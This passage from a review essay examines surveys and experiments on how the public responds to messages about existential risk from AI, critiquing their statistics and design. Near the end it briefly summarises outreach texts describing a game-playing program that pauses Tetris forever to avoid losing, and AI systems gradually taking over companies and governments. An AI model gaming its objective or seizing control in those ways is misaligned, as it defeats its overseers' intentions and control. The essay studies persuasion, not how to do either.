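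The high score for AI safety is easy to over-interpret. *Would UK respondents like “effective altruism” or “Global catastrophic risk reduction” more?*, a prediction market that Moss set up, reproduces the descriptions people saw. The one for AI safety was the moderate description from the American study, about research and regulation, so someone could give it a 7 while thinking only of scams and deepfakes. The longtermism description it was compared with didn't mention AI, so the 78% doesn't come from a comparison of two ways of explaining the same danger.

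The researchers also asked which topic people would most like to learn about. Catastrophic risk reduction came first, AI safety was close behind, and longtermism was again last. Pandemic preparedness did relatively poorly even though people liked it, perhaps because they felt they knew enough about it after Covid-19.

Rethink Priorities tentatively conclude that it may be better to promote AI safety directly, or as part of reducing catastrophic risk, than through longtermism. This supports one of Alexander's two claims, that the word "longtermism" is a poor way to introduce the subject to the public. His other claim was that "you and everyone you know might die" is a compelling pitch, but none of the three studies tested a message like it.

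### The prediction markets

Results like these can look obvious afterwards. To check whether people could have predicted them, Moss opened six markets on Manifold, a site where users bet play money on future events or unpublished results. The bettors got four of the six wrong.

Bettors correctly expected Americans to prefer the label "global catastrophic risk reduction" to "existential security", and "existential risk reduction" to "longtermism". All four of their mistakes were about the British study, and in each one they underrated a cause aimed at preventing disaster. They gave a 72% chance that people would like effective giving more than AI safety, and a 62% chance that people would like it more than pandemic preparedness. They gave a 67% chance that effective altruism would beat catastrophic risk reduction, and the same chance that more people would want to learn about pandemic preparedness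 than about AI safety.

Bettors in the markets got four of the six questions wrong, which is a reason to test messages instead of guessing but only weak evidence that nobody can guess well. The bettors were never very confident. If their probabilities had been right, they should have expected about four correct answers, and with six independent questions they would still have got two or fewer right about 9% of the time. The questions weren't independent, since several of the mistakes came from overrating effective giving and effective altruism among the same 1,200 people. Moss had also chosen only comparisons that he already knew were statistically significant.

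### Liking a label and being persuaded

In all three studies, people said how much they liked a term or description. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone became more worried about AI or more willing to support a law. They also didn't test any arguments, so, as Rethink Priorities acknowledge, people might still respond better to a longtermist argument than to one about catastrophic risk. In their earlier work, some messages had been much more effective than others.

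The studies also asked each person to rate several items, which makes differences easier to detect but encourages people to compare. In real life, people usually meet one of these ideas alone, and an item that looks weak beside AI safety might then seem acceptable. Moss told a reader that he would want each person to see only one name if he were estimating how many more people would take an interest in one than in another.

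Rethink Priorities planned to test more wordings, partly to see whether people dislike references to "extinction", and to use realistic advertisements. *Framing EA* (Moss, 2025) reports the follow-up experiments, which tested taglines for effective altruism. Taglines with the phrase "doing good better" attracted less support, and the team replicated this result, but it doesn't show how to describe AI risk.

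### Agreement with the Center for AI Safety statement

Someone can like the idea of making AI safe and still find extinction far-fetched, so Rethink Priorities' 2023 surveys on the Center for AI Safety statement are better evidence about whether people believed extinction warnings, though those surveys are more than three years old.

On 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the center announced the statement, Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 American adults and adjusted the results to match the population. It estimated that 59% of adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When it asked about support instead of agreement, 58% supported the statement and 22% opposed it. People aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree, but a majority of every age group agreed.

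Despite this agreement, an estimated 68% of adults worried at most "only a little bit" in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. When asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, people most often answered about 1%. The median was 15%, and some very high answers raised the mean to 26%. Many of those who agreed with the statement must therefore have thought extinction unlikely.

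Even the finding that people think extinction is unlikely depends on how the question is asked. In their previous survey, Rethink Priorities offered answers in words, and an estimated 66% of Americans chose "not at all likely". When people could give a percentage in June, only 13% said zero. These results could be used to support opposite claims about whether the public believes extinction warnings, but opinion probably hadn't changed that much between the surveys. Someone who thinks the chance is 3% might well choose "not at all likely" from a list, and people who rarely use percentages may write down 10% or 20% for something they consider remote.

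To study why people disagreed, Rethink Priorities recruited a separate sample of 1,101 Americans later in 2023 and sorted the written answers of the 342 who disagreed. They didn't weight this sample, so its 31% disagreement isn't evidence that opinion had changed since June. Besides the main objections described earlier, about 9% said that humans would stay in control of AI, another 9% pointed to its benefits, and 5% thought AI couldn't do such harm, often because it has no feelings.

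About ten people (2.9%) dismissed the danger as science fiction. That is fewer than many campaigners feared, but the researchers counted only people who said so explicitly. Others who called the risk far-fetched may have had the same thought.

The 23% who rejected extinction were about 80 people, or 7% of everyone in the sample. This doesn't show that the other 93% believed in the risk. Moss explained to a reader who had made a similar mistake that some people may doubt extinction but still agree with the statement, or disagree but give a different reason. Rethink Priorities' press release, *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*, mistakenly gives 7.9% as the share who thought AI was not yet a threat. The full report puts that share at 21.6%, and 7.9% is the share who gave that reason and also said that other problems mattered more.

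The "not yet" answers are probably the most out of date. One person complained that Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message. Another had written a paper on the dangers of AI in 1984 and noted that 39 years later we were still here. Many seemed to think it obvious that if AI couldn't cause extinction in 2023, it didn't need to be a priority that year.

Younger people who disagreed were more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43% against 28%), and many of these answers mentioned climate change. Older people more often denied that AI would cause extinction (28% against 19%), a barely significant difference. The researchers hadn't planned either comparison and say such differences should be confirmed in a larger study. Readers of the report argued about whether the Center for AI Safety should have included climate change in its sentence. Some thought leaving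 it out had alienated people on the left, and others thought including it would have alienated people on the right, but none of them cited a test.

An extinction warning describes the worst possible outcome, but Rethink Priorities cautiously suggest that a warning about severe harm in general might persuade more people if fewer believe the one about extinction. Comparing AI risk to nuclear war makes clear that the danger is much bigger than job losses, but it also gives people something else to disagree with.

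The written answers can't show how large these drawbacks are. People often don't know why they hold an opinion, and someone who objects to the comparison with nuclear war might have disagreed even without it. Rethink Priorities recommended experiments that vary whether a message mentions extinction and whether it mentions other threats alongside AI.

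## The Zurich experiments with news headlines about AI

In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments to test whether news about existential risk from AI makes people care less about the harm AI is already doing. Some participants read such news and others did not.

### The distraction hypothesis

The debate over this question grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk objected that people can care about both kinds of risk and how they connect.

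"Distraction" can be psychological or institutional. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may find a biased hiring program trivial by comparison. Newspapers, parliaments and funders can also be distracted, because their space, time and money are limited. Hoes and Gilardi tested for the psychological kind.

The headlines could also have the opposite effect. If a headline convinces people that AI could destroy humanity, they may also think it is more capable of spreading lies or taking jobs.

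### What participants saw

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of three groups that read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone or political slant between newspapers would not affect the results.

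| Study | Date | Participants | Main questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 Americans | Capability |
| 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Likelihood and impact |
| 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 Americans | Capability, likelihood and impact |

All the participants came from Prolific, in samples balanced for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

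Even in a uniform style, the stories differ in much more than the kind of risk. Hoes and Gilardi also use "existential" and "catastrophic" for the same set of headlines. Their results therefore can't separate the effects of warning about extinction, a disaster that humanity survives, and the loss of the future.

Because the control group read nothing, some of the difference between the groups could come simply from reading about AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026) found signs of such an effect when they showed people political statements about AI and the economy. Optimistic, pessimistic and balanced statements all slightly increased support for redistribution and, less clearly, for regulating big technology companies. Optimistic statements are unlikely to persuade people to support regulation, so thinking about AI may in itself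 have changed some people's answers.

### Capability, likelihood and impact

Participants rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits separately. The capability question described earlier did not separate how likely a harm is from how bad it would be. The researchers measured likelihood by asking whether each outcome would occur within the next ten years, and impact by asking how significant it would be if it did.

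Participants in Study 3 thought that AI was much less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and that existential harm was less likely. This fits the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which existential risk was the weakest theme.

Strangely, participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as the impact of immediate risks, even though they were told to assume that the harm had happened. Few people can think that the end of humanity would matter no more than misinformation. The scale may partly explain this, since someone who gives mass unemployment an 8 has only two points left for extinction. The word "significant" is also vague, and participants gave AI's benefits about the same score. Some may have been unable to take the existential scenarios seriously enough to imagine them.

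In the University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that respondents were "much more worried" about present risks. None of the three questions measured worry. Participants rated present harms as more likely, and greater worry is a reasonable inference from that, but people can also worry about things they consider improbable.

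### What the existential headlines changed

The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was among people who read the existential headlines than in the control group. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Difference | *p* | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
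| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
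| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing existential harm. In both studies, the effect was about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, or 6% of its four-point range. On the ten-point scale, the effect was 0.31 points, or about 3% of its nine-point range. It isn't clear why having more answer options should halve the effect, and the true size may lie somewhere in between.

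Six of the seven ratings for immediate harm went up among people who had read that AI might destroy humanity, though only the rise in Study 1 is still statistically significant after adjustment. The ratings should have fallen if existential headlines distracted people from immediate harm. If anything, these readers seem to have thought AI slightly more capable of causing it.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact in Study 2. People who think extinction warnings distract from immediate harms would expect this result most, because a biased hiring program remains just as likely after someone reads about extinction but may seem less important. The same participants rated immediate harms as somewhat more likely, so they may have considered these harms probable but minor compared with extinction.

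### Adjusting for 69 hypotheses

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses (18 for the first study, 27 for the second and 24 for the third). If the headlines had no effect on anything, each test would still have a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result. On average, about three or four of the 69 would be false alarms, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 97%. Preregistration doesn't prevent false alarms, but it lets readers count the planned tests and judge how much to discount a single significant result.

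The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each *p*-value by the number of tests. With 24 tests, a *p*-value of 0.04 becomes 0.96. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it also hides many real effects.

The published numbers fit a gentler method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the share of false alarms expected among the results called significant. The researcher sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests *m* divided by its rank *k*:

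$$p_{\text{adjusted}} = p \times \frac{m}{k}$$

If a later value in the list is smaller after this step, it replaces the earlier one. If 0.04 was the fourth smallest of the 24 *p*-values in Study 3, its adjusted value would be 0.04 × 24/4, or 0.24. Hoes and Gilardi report 0.25, and rounding can explain the difference.

Adjusting p-values makes evidence for an effect easier to dismiss, so it is cautious when researchers claim to have found an effect but less cautious when they claim there is none. The distraction hypothesis was one of the main hypotheses in each study, and someone who had tested it alone in Study 2 would have reported a clear fall in perceived impact. Even the adjusted p-value of 0.051 is only 0.001 above the usual cutoff, which is too small a difference to matter.

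### Finding no consistent drop

Study 3 is therefore better evidence against distraction than the adjustment is. It repeated the impact question with 4,800 new participants and found a rise of 0.11, which could easily be due to chance.

This result is compatible with no effect or with a small one in either direction. The published *p*-value implies a standard error of about 0.15, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.4. A drop as large as the 0.42 in Study 2 is therefore very unlikely, at least among the kind of people who took part in Study 3, but a drop of 0.1 or 0.2 points on a ten-point scale remains possible.

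Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that an effect is too small to matter. Before collecting data, they choose the smallest drop they would care about, such as half a point, and afterward they check whether the confidence interval excludes it. Study 3 would pass with a threshold of half a point but fail with a tenth of a point. The choice of threshold depends on a reader's judgment about how much distraction is tolerable.

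The two studies' estimates of the effect on perceived impact differ by 0.53 points. If the true effect were the same in both, a gap that large would appear less than 2% of the time. An average that gives more weight to the more precise study shows a drop of roughly 0.15 to 0.2 points, with an interval that just reaches zero. These figures are approximate because they are calculated from rounded *p*-values. On this one measure, the evidence slightly favors distraction.

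Half the participants in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American. In Study 2, each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. In Study 3, everyone rated all the statements, so even the control group read several about existential harm. If comparison with extinction makes present harms look smaller, the questionnaire may have had that effect on everyone in Study 3, and the headlines would then have had a smaller additional effect.

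The rating task may miss the kind of distraction that critics have in mind. A participant can give high scores to both bias and extinction, but a person who spends the evening reading about one problem can't spend that time reading about another. A ranking comes closer to measuring this distraction because it forces people to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank the harms, but the results in their article are for the separate ratings.

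In the press release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". This is a fair summary and more careful than the article's title, which states without qualification that existential risk narratives "do not distract". The experiments can't show the effect of reading such headlines for years, since participants read five of them in one sitting.

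Distraction could also work the other way, with news about bias or job losses making people less concerned about extinction. The experiments included a group that could test this, and Hoes and Gilardi plotted its ratings, but their article discusses only the effects of the existential headlines.

### Distraction in newspapers and governments

Critics have continued to make the institutional argument since the Zurich results appeared in April 2025. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compared AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that the AI industry instead defends itself by flooding public debate with possible future risks.

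That could be true even if no reader's opinion of present harms changed. A minister might be as worried about biased software as before and still use the year's only AI bill for something else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on people who treat AI as if it were human, makes this distinction too. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's finding counts against a simple form of the hypothesis about individuals, but considers the effects on public agendas, funding, expertise and regulators an open question.

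*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the institutional argument into steps. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, which distracts from addressing harm today. Critics who make this argument need to show that the talk increased investment, and that the extra investment made it harder to address present harms. But ChatGPT may have attracted the investment instead, and faster AI development may then have made more people worry about existential risk.

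A second version concerns the prominence of technology executives. According to the philosophical analysis, the critics have a stronger case here, since executives who oppose regulation while promising to regulate themselves could well draw attention away from current harms. But it remains unclear whether talk of existential risk made those executives prominent.

Survey experiments aren't much help in testing these claims. A better test would compare newspaper coverage, regulators' work and research funding before and after extinction warnings became common. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effects of the warnings from those of ChatGPT's release, which came before them.

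### Policies and petitions

Across the three studies, Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including support for AI policies, support for a petition on responsible AI development and whether people signed it. Their article covers only the outcomes on capability, likelihood and impact. It gives overall averages, with no separate results for liberals and conservatives.

Battiston and colleagues measured both policy demand and petition signing, but they used made-up political statements about automation and AI instead of news. In late 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. The pessimistic statement was a prediction of fewer jobs and worse working conditions, with a promise to protect workers. The optimistic one was a prediction of new jobs and higher productivity, with a promise to promote AI. A balanced statement combined the two, and a control group read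 no statement.

In the control group, 64% of people wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised the share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. These effects of a present-harm framing show that a short text can change demand for policy as well as beliefs about AI.

The optimistic and balanced statements lowered the share of participants willing to sign a petition by about 3 points, a less encouraging result for campaigners. Each statement included a promise that the government would act, which may have made a petition seem less necessary. Participants could choose an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition, and those who said they would sign one received a link to it on Change.org.

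Almost 43% of all participants said they intended to sign, but only about 3% did. With so few signatures, a difference between the statements in how many they produced would be hard to detect even in a study of this size.

### Experiments with news articles

Participants in the Zurich experiments read only headlines and lead texts. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments that used whole articles, conducted in Germany in August 2025. These experiments studied trust in AI, not fear of catastrophe, but their results show how much small details can change the effects of news.

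In the first experiment, 862 people read an article about a chatbot that gave patients better answers than doctors did. The researchers varied whether the article emphasized progress or risk, and whether it described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, precise and objective, or neither. When the description was neutral, people who read the progress version trusted AI 0.43 points more on a seven-point scale than people who read the risk version.

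Silva Luna and colleagues' model shows the 0.43-point difference only for the neutral description, though they summarize the result as progress framing increasing trust. When a couple of adjectives described the chatbot as warm or precise, the difference between the progress and risk versions almost disappeared, at about 0.03 points for the warm chatbot and about −0.05 for the precise one.

The researchers measured four outcomes and used the Bonferroni method to correct for multiple tests, which meant multiplying each *p*-value by four. The result for trust remained significant, with its *p*-value rising from 0.001 to 0.004, but the result for perceived usefulness rose from 0.015 to 0.06 and was no longer significant.

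The Zurich researchers preregistered a plan to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions. That rule would have removed 73.5% of the participants in the first experiment, so they raised the limit to five blocks before analyzing any data. They disclosed the change, and the original plan is public.

In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labor shortages, then talked to a chatbot about another subject. The article's framing had no detectable direct effect on how much they trusted the chatbot. The progress version reduced fear, and less fear was associated with more trust, but this indirect effect was only about 0.05 points.

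*Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* describes an experiment more closely related to extinction. Shortly after the launch of Moltbook, a social network where AI agents talk to each other, 170 Americans read a short article about either such networks or human-centered uses of AI. Those who read about the networks saw AI as more of an existential threat, and the effect came mostly from heavy AI users.

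A report about something AI systems are already doing may therefore raise the fear of extinction. But the comparison article could have been reassuring, and without a group that read nothing, the experiment can't show which article changed people's answers. The sample is also small, with 85 people in each group. An experiment of that size has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is 0.43 standard deviations or more, which is a large effect for a short article. The claim about heavy users depends on even smaller groups, so it needs a much larger replication.

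## Tests that explain the extinction argument at length

The Zurich participants read headlines that linked AI to the end of humanity, but a headline has little room to explain how that could happen. Other researchers gave people reasons to believe it could, through news articles, videos, short written arguments and an hour-long public event. Most of these researchers wanted the public to worry more about AI, and most did not use a control group.

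### News articles and videos, 2022–2023

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of threats to humanity's survival, ran its first test in December 2022. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes ten surveys on Prolific, each testing a different news item on 50 American or Dutch adults. The seven items in English included a CNN segment featuring Stephen Hawking's warning about AI, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie and a Vox article that makes the case in 500 words. The other three were Dutch newspaper articles.

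Before and after the item, participants listed three events they thought could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. The Observatory counted someone's awareness as raised if AI appeared on the list for the first time or moved up it. By this measure, awareness rose in 26% to 64% of participants, depending on the item, and the average was 40%. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

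A reader, Vasco Grilo, objected that the scoring treats anyone who moved down as unaffected. This probably made little difference for the lists, since only the 7% or so of participants who had named AI beforehand could move it down. The average estimate avoids the problem because it includes people who lowered their estimates.

Why people named AI is less clear. Someone who has just watched a video about AI ending humanity, and is then asked to list causes of extinction, will think of AI whether or not the video convinced them. They may also guess the survey's purpose and give the answer the organizer seems to want. A control group who watched a video about AI with no mention of extinction would have shown how many people name AI just because it is on their minds.

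Psychologists call hints about the expected answer *demand characteristics*, and they disagree about how much these matter. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers varied such hints. On average, answers moved toward the hypothesis by about 0.21 standard deviations, though the effects varied a lot. The hints seem to matter less in online surveys. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) argue from studies with more than 12,000 participants that online survey experiments are robust to them. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) reports that telling some of its 2,254 Prolific participants the hypothesis had no detectable effect on their behavior or attitudes.

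These results make it less likely that the Observatory's participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But the purpose of a before-and-after test is unusually easy to guess, because everyone answers the same questions before and after a single message.

With 50 people per item, the gap between 26% and 64% is too large to be explained by chance, even after allowing for the 45 possible pairs of items. The CNN segment did especially well, but one segment isn't enough to show why. One reader credited Hawking's reputation. Another replied that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking hadn't done especially well, and that most of the CNN segment was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who speaks very smoothly.

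Videos raised estimates by about 4.8 points more than articles did. But there were only three videos, and all the Dutch items were articles, so the effect of format is hard to separate from the effects of country and content. The rise was about 4.3 points larger among women than among men, and about 3.0 points larger among people with a bachelor's degree than among people with other levels of education. Peter Wildeford warned in the comments that Prolific users are quite liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The Observatory's averages could therefore be too high or too low for the general public.

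### Trusted outlets and support for a pause

In April 2023, weeks after an open letter called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems, the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on Americans. Its *AI x-risk in the news* reports a sample of 350 people, 50 for each item. This time, participants also rated their concern from 0 to 10.

| Item | Awareness raised | Change in extinction estimate (points) | Change in concern (0–10) |
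|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist*, on how to stop AI "going rogue" | 52% | about +8 | +1.5 |
| CNN, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell | 48% | +9 | +1.5 |
| CNBC, with the NYU professor Gary Marcus | 48% | +9 | +1.3 |
| *Time*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | +11 | +1.3 |
| *Time*, by Barten and Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about +4 | +1.3 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about +4 | +0.9 |
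| Fox News video | about 30% | about +8 | +0.7 |

More than 80% of participants said they had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN or *Time*, compared with about 58% for Fox News. The Observatory suggests that warnings work better when they come from a reputable source. That is plausible, but the items also differed in content. The Fox News video showed the White House responding to concerns about AI and made little case for extinction risk, yet it raised estimates about as much as the item from *The Economist* did.

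The gap in awareness between *The Economist* and Fox News was 22 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 41. Seven items make 21 pairs, so about one pair would look this different by chance even if all the items worked equally well. The Observatory could have tested trust itself by showing everyone the same article under different logos.

Longer articles also tended to raise awareness more, although the *Washington Post* article did much worse than a *Salon* article of similar length. The Observatory says it would need more data before drawing a conclusion.

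The Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium* covers the policy questions from the same round. Before seeing an item, 24% of participants said AI labs should pause training systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months, and 39% said so afterward. Support for a government-imposed pause rose from 22% to 35%.

Support for a pause by the labs was highest (54%) after the CNN and CNBC items, in which Russell and Marcus argued for one. People may therefore have responded to a specific proposal and the expert making it, as well as to the danger. Support for a pause fell in the Fox News surveys.

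Participants also said how likely they were to vote in a referendum on a pause. The average rose by 1.5 points out of 10 after the CNN item and after Yudkowsky's article, and by 0.3 or less after the Fox News items. The question measures interest in the issue more than support for a pause, since someone who planned to vote against it could also give a 10.

When a reader asked whether the sample was too small, the Existential Risk Observatory replied that a small sample can still show a large change. That is correct as far as chance is concerned, but a larger sample couldn't make up for the missing control group.

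The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans to list possible causes of extinction without showing them anything first. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, in 2026. The group calls the measure rough and doesn't think the 34% means much by itself. Still, an article that introduced many readers to the idea in 2023 would now reach far more people who had already heard it.

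### Eleven short arguments, 2024

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran a poll to learn which arguments for AI risk ordinary people find convincing. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the "small and scrappy" poll, which reached about 570 people in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. AI Impacts recruited them in the United States through Positly, an online survey service.

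Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, said what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5 and gave their estimate again. Their estimates therefore covered both extinction and a loss of power that everyone might survive.

The arguments were short, with two to four steps each in the versions published as AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. The "second species" argument is that humans dominate other animals because we think and coordinate better, so if AI has abilities superior to ours, it will dominate us in the same way. The "catastrophic tools" argument is that AI will speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and make them available to more people.

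In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Under the Observatory's scoring rule, AI Impacts could have reported that the arguments raised awareness among 20% of people, and the result would have left out the 15% who lowered their estimate.

Even the overall increase is uncertain. In a group of 500, those percentages are about 100 people who moved up and 75 who moved down. If each of the 175 people who changed their answers had been equally likely to move up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time.

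Arguments about familiar human processes getting out of control raised estimates the most. Besides "catastrophic tools", these were the arguments that AI could give some people the power to bring about a future others would find catastrophic, and that events could move too fast for people to control. Arguments about AI as a new kind of rival came next. Arguments based on the opacity of AI systems, on competition and on the size of AI's effects did poorly, and an appeal to expert opinion did worst.

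Someone who prefers catastrophe framing to extinction framing might welcome this ranking, but only about 45 people read each argument. If 20% of them raised their estimate, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{45}} \approx 0.12$$

or 12 percentage points in either direction. The true share could be anywhere from 8% to 32%. To tell two such arguments apart, AI Impacts would have needed a gap of about 17 points, and with 55 pairs of arguments, two or three pairs would look different by chance. A typical argument moved about nine people up and seven down, so a few people changing their minds could reorder much of the list.

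Combining similar arguments would give larger groups, but AI Impacts had already seen the results when it described arguments about human processes as doing better. A new poll could test whether they do.

The answer format affected the results too. People who used a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. People who chose from ranges gave lower estimates than those who typed a number or used a slider. AI Impacts suspects that options such as "<1%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Rethink Priorities had a similar problem in its 2023 surveys when it switched from words to percentages.

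### The argument about music

One of the eleven texts was a control. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from the bottom for raising estimates and third from the top for being compelling.

AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell a good argument from random noise. A more charitable explanation is that people rated the argument they had read. The claim that AI will help to make music is easy to accept, and a participant could find it compelling without seeing any threat in it. All eleven texts had average ratings between 2 and 3, so the control could come third without a high rating.

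A "compelling" rating is a poor measure of whether an argument changed someone's belief. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%.

The poll's best feature is its control, which shows what happens when people read something about AI and then answer the same question again. AI Impacts found that the control "looked a lot like other arguments". But only 45 people read it, too few to detect a modest difference, so the real arguments may still have had an effect.

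The poll also gives little sign that people were trying hard to please the researchers. They were told that they were about to read an argument for a threat to humanity, and they answered the same question before and after reading it. Anyone who wanted to help could easily have guessed that they should raise their estimate, yet four in five didn't.

### Counterarguments and a quoted 5%

In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 didn't change it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall.

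With counterarguments, 18% of people raised their estimate, about the same as the 20% who did in the main round without them. But 53% lowered it, compared with 15% in the main round. The counterarguments seem to have given skeptical readers a reason to lower their estimate without stopping others from raising theirs.

The two versions ran in different rounds, so something else may also have changed between them. For instance, if more people in the first round used a slider, that would explain some of the extra movement, but not why so much of it was downward.

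The counterarguments also came last, with no responses to them. For example, the published reply to the argument that AI's large impacts bring large risks is that small changes can have large impacts too, so by the same reasoning "perhaps we should never leave the house". A reader suggested adding a response to each counterargument to see whether the effect would disappear. That test would be closer to a real debate and more useful to campaigners, whose audiences will eventually hear objections.

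A different reader suggested that the appeal to expert opinion failed because the experts' figure was reassuring to more than half of the participants. The text told people that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction, but participants' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%.

Suppose that everyone moves a fraction *w* of the way from their own estimate toward the experts' figure of 5%. The average then changes by

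$$w \times (5 - 24) = -19w$$

percentage points. If people move a tenth of the way, the average falls by about 1.9 points, even though everyone who started below 5% has raised their estimate. A speaker who quotes 5% to shock people who think the chance is close to zero will have the opposite effect on those who had already guessed 20%.

If this explanation is right, the fall should be smaller among people who chose from ranges, since they started with lower estimates. AI Impacts could check this. But expert opinion ranked last based on only about 45 people, so there may be less to explain than there seems.

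A lower estimate doesn't necessarily mean less worry. Someone may write down 11% without much thought, then be alarmed that researchers take even a 5% chance seriously. Experts can also warn people without giving a number, as AI executives did in statements that focus groups later heard.

### Four explanations in three minutes

Noah Wilson believes that only a mass movement can make AI safe, and he ran a pilot study to test how easily short texts change people's minds. He randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four texts. He recruited 80 through Prolific, and the other 20 were friends and family, whom he thanks for months of conversation about AI risk. His paper, *Effective AI Outreach*, gives no fieldwork date but refers to news from January 2025.

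One text reported experts' warnings. Another explained that AI systems may take their goals literally, like a program that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever. A third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, but can't tell honest applicants from schemers. The last was a story in which AI systems gradually take over companies and governments.

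Afterward, Wilson asked whether the reading had changed people's concern about catastrophic risks from AI and their views on federal regulation. He scored "less" as −1, "no change" as 0, "slightly more" as 1, "moderately more" as 2 and "much more" as 3.

| Text | Average time | Concern | Support for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' warnings | 1 min 37 s | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| Literal goals | 3 min 5 s | 1.24 | 1.60 |
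| Eight-year-old | 3 min 11 s | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| Gradual loss of control | 4 min 11 s | 1.88 | 2.04 |

Overall, 79% said they were more concerned and 81% more supportive of regulation. Wilson describes the finding that short texts can influence concern about AI as definitive. These figures are much higher than in the AI Impacts poll, where only 20% raised their estimates, but much of the difference is probably due to the questions.

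Wilson offered three answers that meant "more" and one that meant "less". Random answers would have been "more" 60% of the time and averaged 1.0. The actual averages were 1.50 for concern and 1.70 for regulation.

People are also bad at reporting how much their attitudes have changed. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) show that they often report their current attitude instead. Someone who has wanted strict AI regulation for years may tick "much more supportive" because it is the closest option to "I strongly support this".

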